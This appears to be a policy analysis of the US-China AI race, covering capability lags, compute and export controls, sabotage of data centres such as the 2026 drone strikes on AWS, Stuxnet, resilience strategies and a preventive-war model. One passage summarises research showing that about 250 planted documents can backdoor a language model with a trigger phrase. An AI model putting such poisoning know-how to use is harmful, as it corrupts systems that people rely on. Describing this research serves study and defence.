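| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

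Epoch AI got the four-month figure with a generous rule, which counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. When the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

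The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI included unpublished tests and found it about as good as the eight-month-old GPT-5. V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished programming test. One likely reason is that developers can train their models towards published tests. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap a little, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies that may not run them well.

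In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, which is building the part of a website that users see. Axios reported the news under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

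China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. A percentage like this is hard to convert into time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was within three points of the American frontier in mathematics but eight months behind overall.

None of these studies covers models that companies have built but not released. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for them, because Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. That would make the real lead about nine months. The lead could be longer if a company had an AGI that it used only for its own research.

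A lead measured in months also does not show whether a rival has become dangerous. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, because a system that can run a cyber campaign on its own is a threat even if an American system is better. He writes that relative rankings encourage complacency when the lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. On this view, a lead gives the United States time to prepare. For example, if the best American model can break into a power company's network today, American power companies have perhaps six months to repair the weaknesses before a Chinese model can do the same.

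### How a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A rival that stays four months behind may still be falling further behind in ability. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, matching an American model that was 3.4 months older. But American companies had made a large jump within those few months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) points out that the best closed model had by then reached 60.

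The size of the gap depends on how fast the leader is improving. If ability doubles every D months and the rival is L months behind, the leader's systems are better by a factor of

2^(L / D)

"Ability" here needs a scale on which doubling makes sense. One candidate is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

| Time for ability to double | Gap with a 4-month lag | Gap with an 8-month lag |
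|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 256 times |

Suppose the leader's AI can do tasks that would take a person a 40-hour week, and the rival is four months behind. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every four months, the rival's AI can do 20-hour tasks. If it doubles every month, the rival's AI can do only two-and-a-half-hour tasks. The lag is still four months, but the leader's AI can now do research for a week unsupervised, while the rival's needs new instructions several times a day.

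Even at today's pace, an eight-month lag means a considerable difference in capability. CAISI rates models on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which makes its odds roughly 13 times as good. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

### Why the follower may speed up too

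The table assumes that only the leader's pace matters, but a rival four months behind would reach the same breakthroughs four months later. Suppose that ability doubles every four months in both countries until AI can take over research, and every month after that. In the four months between the leader reaching that point and the rival reaching it, the leader goes from 2 times the rival's ability to 16 times. Then the rival's ability also starts doubling every month, and the ratio stays at 16.

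If each generation of AI keeps speeding up research on the next, the leader's advantage grows again. But if progress runs into limits and slows to a doubling every eight months, a rival still four months behind would soon trail by a factor of only 1.4. A leader that wanted to make its advantage permanent would then have only months to do so, which is little time to build factories or re-equip an army.

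Copying shortens this period. If theft, distillation or published results brought the rival to automated research after two months instead of four, the leader's advantage would peak at a factor of 4. Following also takes fewer resources than leading, because the follower can skip the leader's failed experiments.

The leader's advantage in compute would help it stay ahead. Automated researchers would have to test their ideas by training models, and the supply of chips would limit how many they could test. This limit would slow an intelligence explosion, especially in the country with fewer chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, sees little reason why laboratories with less compute should find more efficient methods sooner, since they can run fewer experiments, though some people expect Chinese laboratories to make up for their shortage this way.

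According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that on past trends the 16-fold American compute advantage would produce a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation lets rivals recover about half of it. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so before distillation each doubling is worth a little over three months.

By this rule of thumb, American companies would lose about three months of their lead if they gave half their compute to safety research. China would also gain about three months if it doubled its compute while American compute stayed the same. The rule is reliable only if the past trend continues, and the estimate for distillation rests on little evidence, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model.

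The leader's pace also affects a rival that relies partly on the leader's results. Suppose that learning from American models saves China six months, and that Washington made companies wait an extra six months before releasing each new model. Chinese laboratories would then get those models six months later, so the balance might hardly change, according to ChinaTalk. This is encouraging for Amodei's plan to use part of the lead to be more cautious. But delaying releases would not slow a rival that already had access to the laboratory, or one whose research no longer needed American models.

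### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Much therefore depends on whether the doubling time is already falling. Progress sped up once, in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 than before. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason step by step, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. So the speed-up may well have come from human researchers finding a better way to train models, without any help from automated research.

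The companies' own figures for 2026 suggest that they are automating more of their research. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although people supervise this work and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

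These figures describe who does the work, and faster work does not always mean better models. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), sees no improvement in how OpenAI's models perform on real research tasks. Epoch's index also shows no clear acceleration. Up to September 2026 it was rising by about 14 points a year, much as it had since late 2024.

Both sides could be right. Suppose AI did 26% of a laboratory's research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. The work would take 74% of the time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. An increase of that size could easily be too small to detect in a noisy benchmark index, or could just offset the growing difficulty of the problems. If there were always enough chips for the experiments, research would go ten times as fast at 90% automation and a hundred times as fast at 99%.

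Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, when people had only a few tasks left to hand over to AI. The evidence from 2026 is consistent with a modest speed-up. It does not support a doubling time of one month, but the evidence would probably look much the same a year before doubling times became that short. A rival that watched only published benchmarks could get very little warning.

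### Chips and rented computers

A leader can extend its lead by slowing its rivals as well as by moving faster. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that a lack of compute is what holds them back, and the 16-fold American advantage in compute makes this plausible.

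The United States has not applied the controls consistently. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was far better than anything China made, to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. The next month the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. The Chinese government was wary of them because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. So the decision seems to have affected China's compute less than people on either side of the argument expected.

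Smugglers supply China with some of the advanced AI chips that Nvidia cannot sell there. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the trade. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

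Chinese companies could also legally rent advanced chips in other countries, which a regulation of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s, whereas the largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Exporters also need licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

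Under the new rule, officials will review applications case by case rather than impose a ban, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule's effect depends on how many they approve. The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent computing power below the limit in many separate places. That would be enough to serve customers or run modest experiments, but poorly suited to training one very large model. Enforcement relies on data centres knowing who ultimately owns their customers, which shell companies can hide.

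The estimate of a 16-fold American advantage in compute already includes what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. If the rule cut their total compute by a third, the advantage would rise to 24-fold, which would add about two months to the lead at the rate the Institute for Progress used. Tom's Hardware included the other obstacles that Chinese laboratories face and estimated that they could lag by up to nine months. These figures suggest that better controls can add months to the lead, but give no reason to expect them to add years.

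### China's own chips

Controls on chip-making equipment may last longer than controls on chips, because the equipment for a factory is harder to smuggle. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for this, and the Netherlands does not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which produce fewer working chips for the same effort.

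In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading AI chip in 2026. A plan is weak evidence of output, and Qian warns that Americans who worry about China often mistake ambitions for achievements. But there is evidence that Chinese developers are getting used to domestic hardware. Remler notes that Zhipu's GLM-5 model, released in February 2026, was compatible with Huawei's chips.

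The export controls give Chinese companies that cannot rely on Nvidia a strong reason to help Huawei improve. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The government's target was to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The value of the controls therefore depends on when AGI arrives. They would work well for a leader that reached it in 2027 or 2028. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, does not expect AGI before the 2030s. By then, the controls might have helped China build a chip industry that Washington could no longer cut off.

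### Tracking, recruitment and covert interference

Washington could catch more smugglers if chips reported their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server and so cannot be in China. Nvidia developed optional location software in late 2025, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location checks compulsory. The method would show that a chip had gone missing, but not who had it, and a smuggler could keep the chip offline. It also would not show whether a Chinese customer was using a chip that was where it should be.

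Recruiting a rival's researchers strengthens the leader and weakens the rival. The United States used to do this without a deliberate policy. The think tank MacroPolo found that 59% of top AI researchers worked there in 2019 and 11% in China. By 2022 the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%. In September 2025 the Trump administration put a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B visa, which many foreign engineers use. Large AI companies can afford the fee, but a policy aimed at drawing talent away from China would make it easier for researchers to move, though it would also bring in more people whom a security officer might distrust.

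The leader could also sabotage a rival's project in secret. A two-month delay would add two months to the lead, more than many legal measures could. But if the rival retaliated with equal success, both countries would lose two months and the lead would be the same as before.

Chip controls work more slowly than sabotage and are easier to evade, but a government can defend them in public and adjust them in negotiations. However, a rival that expects its access to chips to get worse every year may conclude that waiting will weaken its position, a risk that the arithmetic leaves out.

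### Whether China would choose to follow

All these estimates assume that a rival wants to catch up as fast as it can. But China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use, which Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, calls a "fast follower" strategy. He does not claim to know whether Chinese leaders have chosen it.

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee concluded that China spreads its open-weight models deliberately, to make other countries depend on them. The strategy has worked in other industries. The committee compared Chinese AI with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress had called it a security threat, because it was cheap and it worked. Chinese models have the same appeal. UK AISI reports that a long run in the British cyber tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5,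 $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Low prices also make it harder for a follower to become the leader. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, so they have much less to spend on the next generation of models. The Chinese state could make up the difference if it decided that AGI was worth the money.

It is unclear whether China is content to follow. In a report for CNAS, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and thinks the truth is probably a messy and still-changing mix of all four. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide China's AI researchers and companies as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. An American government that assumed China was content to follow could therefore fail to notice if Beijing changed its mind.

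Following the leader is a sensible strategy as long as being second does little harm. A country six months behind in ordinary AI can still sell cheap models, modernise its factories and equip its army. Its position would be much worse if the doubling time fell to a month, and worse still if the leader also stopped selling its best models, because the follower could no longer learn from them. A Chinese government that had planned to come second would have to work out from outside whether this was happening, and would have perhaps a few months to change course.

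## Whether computing sites and supply chains can be protected from sabotage

A rival that could not catch up in time might try to slow the leader down by damaging the computing sites its AI depends on or the factories that supply them. There is no public evidence that any state has done this to keep another from reaching AGI. But Iran attacked American data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 for other reasons, and those attacks are the best guide so far to how well such buildings withstand attack and how long they take to repair.

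### What a saboteur could damage

A single AI computing site can cost tens of billions of dollars. Servers and infrastructure cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity, according to an estimate in *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest site in operation, at about 946 megawatts, which would cost about $47 billion at that price. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans a five-gigawatt complex in Abu Dhabi that could cost $250 billion.

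Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks the size and diversity of American AI already make it difficult to attack effectively, while Delaney considers computing power very centralised. Both could be right, because shutting down American AI altogether would require sabotaging a great many sites, but delaying the next model might only require sabotaging the few large enough to train it.

Damage outside a data centre can stop it too. Chips need steady electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so a site that loses its power or cooling has to shut down even if every chip is intact. Some of the heavy electrical equipment that serves these sites takes two years or more to replace, so stocking spare parts is one of the more useful precautions.

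Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. It has begun production in Arizona, but most of its leading factories are in Taiwan, which China claims and which lies about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland. If those factories stopped, the United States would keep its existing chips but could add few new ones. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds a little over three months to the American lead. If the United States missed two doublings of its compute while China's grew as before, it would lose about six months, most of its present lead. However, a war over Taiwan would do China so much damage that slowing American AI would be a poor reason to start one.

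Damage to software and training data may go unnoticed. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting about 250 documents in a model's training data could make it produce nonsense whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. This is a modest kind of sabotage, and the largest model they tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. But the number of documents needed did not grow with model size, so larger models may be no safer.

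A saboteur could also go after researchers. Assassins killed four Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2012, and the programme continued without them.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

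AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which have separate power and networks so that a fault in one should not stop the others. The drones knocked out two of the UAE's three zones on the same day. About 60 services failed, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that customers lost banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery. The explosions started fires, the authorities cut the power, and the water used to put out the fires ruined more equipment.

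AWS soon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Later that month drones disrupted the Bahrain region again, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). In April the region lost a second zone and went completely offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reported that engineers were still working on the other two UAE zones and that AWS would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

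The main response to the attacks was to move computing work elsewhere. AWS said most customers had done so before the losses became permanent, and the UAE, which is usually strict about keeping data in the country, let some organisations send theirs abroad. Emirati officials have suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences near them. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the planned Abu Dhabi complex, but had not signed a lease more than six months after the attacks.

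A company training a large model could not move so easily. It could copy the model's weights to another country in advance, though each copy would give thieves another target. It would still need chips there, and few sites would have enough spare capacity to replace a very large one. Hindustan Times adds that AI data centres tend to be far larger than the sites Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

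The Gulf sites were also unusually exposed because they stood within 200 miles of Iran, which fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war. Most American computing sites are thousands of miles from China, and a missile attack on them could start a nuclear war. The Gulf attacks are therefore a poor guide to how likely a strike on an American site is, though they are useful for estimating how long the damage could last.

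### How much Stuxnet delayed Iran

A covert attack carries less risk of war, and Stuxnet is the best-known example. Security researchers discovered this computer worm in 2010 and found that it targeted the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. They generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility. The worm made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time.

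Estimates of how long the worm delayed Iran's uranium enrichment vary widely. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated a delay of 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) found little evidence of a lasting delay, because Iran's enrichment capacity had grown while the worm was supposedly destroying its machines. Officials who had approved the operation also had a reason to judge it a success.

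In AI, a much shorter delay would matter. Six months, a third of the lowest official estimate of Iran's delay, would be enough to erase the current American lead if the lower estimates of that lead are right. But AI developers can probably recover faster than Iran did. They can return to an earlier saved version of a model, as Abecassis points out, and they can buy most replacement parts openly, whereas Iran had to smuggle or make many of them. The worm also spread beyond Natanz, and specialists took it apart and published how it worked, so a saboteur cannot count on using the same method twice.

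### When damage looks like an accident

According to Sanger, Iranian engineers at first blamed the broken centrifuges on bad parts or their own incompetence. Engineers at an AI company could easily mistake a few acts of sabotage for ordinary faults, because large training runs fail so often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Most came from hardware faults.

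Better detection would help less than expected if sabotage is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 serious failures are sabotage, and that investigators correctly identify 90% of the sabotage but also mistake 5% of the accidents for sabotage. They would identify nine real attacks and wrongly suspect about 50 accidents. About 15% of the suspected attacks would be real, so a government that retaliated after every one would usually be punishing someone for an accident.

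Even if investigators were sure of sabotage, they would still have to find out who did it. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, writes that no state could bomb American AI sites anonymously, but that a state might well hide its role in a cyberattack or a small act of sabotage. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage, which makes them less tempting.

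Even an open attack can leave doubt about what the attacker intended. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck one of its data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), published two days after the attacks, did not establish whether Iran had meant to hit the data centres. Iran later confirmed that it had targeted Amazon, but a government choosing its response in those first two days would have had to guess Iran's intent.

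### Mueller's three approaches

Mueller groups ways to prevent attacks on AI into three approaches. A leading state could make an attack likely to fail, make the consequences worse for the attacker, or give the rival more reason to leave things as they are.

| Approach | Measures | Cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and pre-empt | Air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and software, spare capacity; destroying the rival's means of attack | Money and slower work, mostly before any attack | The attacker can choose whatever remains exposed; striking first could start a war |
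| Threaten and respond | Red lines, public commitments, retaliation | Little beyond existing forces, unless the state has to carry out the threat | Rivals may not believe threats over small attacks, or may expect to stay hidden |
| Reassure and reward | Openness, joint research, benefits that depend on good behaviour | Some secrecy and some of the lead | The rival may not believe the promises, and shared technology may make it stronger |

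Protection does little to deter attacks if they are cheap. Suppose that a cyberattack costs $1 million, has a 1% chance of success and would be worth $1 billion to the attacker if it succeeded. The attacker would still get back $10 million on average for each $1 million it spent. To make the attack unprofitable, the defender would have to cut its chance of success below 0.1% or penalize the attacker in some other way.

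The threat of retaliation could help protect computing sites and supply chains from sabotage, and it may cost less than guarding every site because the United States already maintains forces to deter China. But threatening only the rival's AI would be a weak deterrent, because the state that is behind might gladly lose its own AI project if the leader lost a better one. Mueller compares this to a chess player giving up a rook to take a queen.

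The leader would therefore have to threaten something the rival valued more, and the rival might doubt that the leader would go so far over a damaged cooling system. A clear red line would make the threat more believable but might encourage attacks just short of it. Mueller notes that a state could also place likely targets near its own civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to lead to escalation. The risk to those civilians would make the threat more credible. Delaney, by contrast, expects sites to be remote under mutual deterrence.

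The leading state could try to reassure its rival with signals of restraint, but Mueller expects this to be hard between Washington and Beijing for now. He thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and stop if the rival misbehaves. Even a joint project that included US allies but not China might reassure Beijing a little, if Chinese leaders thought the allies would restrain Washington.

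Some of these measures conflict, because a state cannot protect its sites as fully as possible and also leave them open to attack to reassure a rival. Mueller recommends starting with measures that help one approach without harming the others, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks. He also wants experts to plan mock attacks on American AI, because the worst weaknesses may not be obvious.

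### How much safety extra sites buy

Spreading the work over more sites is the simplest kind of resilience. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling any one site, and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of disabling all five of a country's sites is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten sites, it falls to about 11%.

These figures are for the loss of every site, and an attacker might be satisfied with less. On average only two of the ten sites would survive, and the chance that at least half would survive is only about 3%. Extra sites are therefore much better at preventing the end of a project than at preventing delays. A rival that only wanted a few months to catch up could succeed even if some of the leader's sites survived.

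Assuming that the sites fail independently is also generous, since they may all run the same software or buy a vital part from the same supplier. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a shared flaw lets the attacker disable every site at once, and that each site's total risk is still 80%.

| | All five sites fail | All ten sites fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 33% | 11% |
| Failures with a shared flaw | 43% | 32% |

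Doubling the number of sites now helps much less. Even a hundred sites could not bring the chance of total failure below 30%, because they would all have the same flaw. The leader would do better to buy from different suppliers, run different software at some sites, or place some of the work in allied countries. But engineers would then have to maintain several systems, and each new supplier would give spies another company to infiltrate.

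The war in the Gulf similarly defeated the redundancy built into Amazon Web Services (AWS). Separate power supplies protect one zone from a fault in another, but not from an enemy that attacks several zones. According to Help Net Security, AWS said that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and was more than its design could withstand.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller built the AGI Rideout strategy on resilience. They explain in RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) that the name comes from nuclear planning. A state that could ride out a nuclear attack did not have to fire back at once. In the 1950s, many people feared that a surprise attack could disarm a superpower. By the late 1960s, both superpowers had forces that were much harder to destroy, so they had more options in a crisis and less reason to act in haste.

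Resilience in the AI industry makes sabotage less rewarding and could also give leaders time to investigate before they respond. If losing one large site would end the American lead, the president might feel forced to respond before anyone knew what had happened. An industry that could carry on without the site would give investigators weeks to find out whether a fire was an accident and, if not, who had started it.

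Frelinger and Mueller compare the approach to AGI to shooting the rapids rather than rowing in a regatta. They think a government has limited influence over how fast the technology moves and cannot see far ahead, so it should concentrate on keeping the boat upright. Amodei, by contrast, wants governments and companies to set the pace. Frelinger and Mueller want defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces so that the rival is not tempted to use a temporary military advantage.

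According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique on a blog, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous uses of AI abroad. The critique objects that new agencies often slow decisions down. It also argues that Frelinger and Mueller contradict themselves by doubting that spies can tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on them to spot the rival's new weapons. The second objection seems too harsh, because armed forces usually have to test and deploy a weapon before they can rely on it, and this is easier to see than progress inside a laboratory.

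The critique also doubts the claim that Rideout would be relatively cheap. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure this year. Adding 5% for protection would cost Amazon alone $11 billion, and duplicating every site would double its spending. Spare parts, backups and a mix of suppliers could be affordable, but enough idle chips to replace a destroyed site would not be. Companies may resist even the cheaper measures, for the same commercial reasons that can lead them to underspend on security.

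The most serious objection to rideout is that a country could keep all its data centres running and still fall too far behind to catch up if a rival's AI began to improve itself very quickly. Frelinger and Mueller expect progress to be uneven across fields and the transition to last longer than many people imagine. If they are right, rideout is a sensible policy. It is also a reasonable precaution for a state that leads, since sabotage would be the main way to take away its lead, but it offers much less to a state that is behind.

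### Whether AGI would favour the defender

Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, expects that an AGI able to make much better cyberattacks could also find and fix the weaknesses those attacks exploit. He thinks the net effect would be unclear if both sides had equally good systems. A leader that had AGI before its rivals would be the only one to benefit for a time, and could search its software, and perhaps that of its power companies and chip suppliers, for flaws that a rival's weaker AI would find later.

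A simple example shows why the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose a network has 1,000 flaws, the defender's AI finds and repairs 90% of them, and the attacker's AI finds half of the rest. The attacker then has 50 ways in. If better AI lets the defender repair 99% and the attacker find 90% of the rest, the attacker has only nine ways in, but one may be enough. Finding a flaw is also quicker than repairing it everywhere, especially in old industrial equipment that operators can't easily switch off.

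AGI would help less against physical attack than against cyberattack, at least at first. It could design better interceptors, but it could also design cheaper drones, and the defender would still have to build walls, bury cables, train guards and repair damage at ordinary speed. The leader's best opportunity is therefore probably in software, where a few months' lead could improve protection without waiting for factories.

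### Whether protection alarms rivals

Most protective measures have little offensive use, and Mueller expects many to pose little threat to anyone. *Analytical Evaluation Report* cautions that officials in Beijing might still see them as preparation for a technological monopoly or a war. Both readings are possible because a state planning to dominate its rivals would also want to protect its data centres first.

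How much a protective measure alarms a rival probably depends on what else it could do. Backups, spare transformers and software repairs also protect against storms and criminals, so a rival has little reason to be alarmed by them. Moving the largest computing sites underground would protect them from missiles, but it would also hide them from satellites, so a rival would be less able to judge how much compute the leader had. Missile batteries around a site would show that the government thought the work inside was worth fighting a war over.

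A leader that moved a computing site underground could reduce rivals' alarm by telling them the site's size and purpose, and perhaps by letting them measure its power supply. This would reveal little about the model inside. It would help a saboteur only slightly, because satellites can already find sites that use as much electricity as a city.

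## When fear of falling behind leads a state to strike first

Rivals that knew the size and purpose of every site would still have to decide whether they could tolerate what the leader was building there. They could attack while they had a fair chance of success, or wait and accept whatever terms a stronger leader offered later. A simple model of this choice from political science gives the conditions under which a rational state would attack, and it implies that the attacker could be the state that already has AGI.

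### When a bad peace is worse than war

James Fearon, who doubts that AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence, asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight when a settlement would leave both of them better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A declining state may go to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect the rival to attack. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* describes this as preferring to fight now for good terms, despite the greater losses, rather than accept a peace on bad terms later.

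In a simple model, two states dispute something worth 1 in total, of which 1 − d comes from the present period and d from the future. If the declining state fights now, it wins everything with probability p and suffers damage worth c. From the next period on, its chance of winning drops to q. The rival suffers damage worth k whenever war happens.

Fighting now is therefore worth p − c on average. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can offer today is everything the present period is worth, or 1 − d. But the rival cannot bind itself to be generous tomorrow. By then it could expect 1 − q − k from a war, so it will not settle for less, and at most q + k is left for the declining state. The declining state attacks if war is worth more than the best peace its rival can offer:

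p − c > (1 − d) + d(q + k)

If d = 0.9, p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and c = k = 0.1, fighting is worth 0.40 and the best possible peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The state therefore attacks, even though the war wastes a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over. If its own cost of war rises to 0.3, fighting is worth only 0.20, so the state keeps the peace even though it still expects to become much weaker.

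Robert Powell gave the condition a more general form in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War follows when the rise in what the rival could get by fighting is larger than what both sides would save by avoiding war today. In the notation used here, this is

d(1 − q − k) − (1 − p − k) > c + k

Rearranging the terms gives the same inequality as before. In the example, the left side is 0.32, which is more than the 0.2 that peace saves when c is 0.1 but less than the 0.4 it saves when c is 0.3.

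Powell's version shows more clearly why the speed of the shift matters. With c at 0.1, the state attacks only if its chance of winning is about to fall from 50% to below about 23% in one period. If that chance instead fell to 10% in ten steps of four points, the state would never attack, because at each step the rival could offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. At the start, for example, fighting would be worth 0.40 and peace up to 0.60.

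The declining state also has to be fairly sure of what is coming. If its leaders think AGI might cut their chance of winning to 10% but might also change nothing, then with the same figures they would attack only if they were more than two-thirds confident that it would cut their chance. All these thresholds come from invented numbers, and nobody can measure p or q for a war over AGI. The model is more useful for showing which beliefs would have to change before a state went to war.

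### What Burdette and Demelash found

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They took no position on whether rapid progress would continue, but asked how it would affect international stability if it did. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the four variables they considered most important in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. The table matches each variable to the model above.

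| Variable | Place in the model | What it depends on for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | The fall from p to q, and how suddenly it comes | How quickly AGI spreads through the economy and the armed forces |
| How well a preventive attack would work | p | Whether a few vulnerable sites hold up the whole project |
| What the attack would cost | c | The risk of retaliation and general war |
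| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | What the state expects from peace | Whether the rival would use its new strength to make extreme demands |

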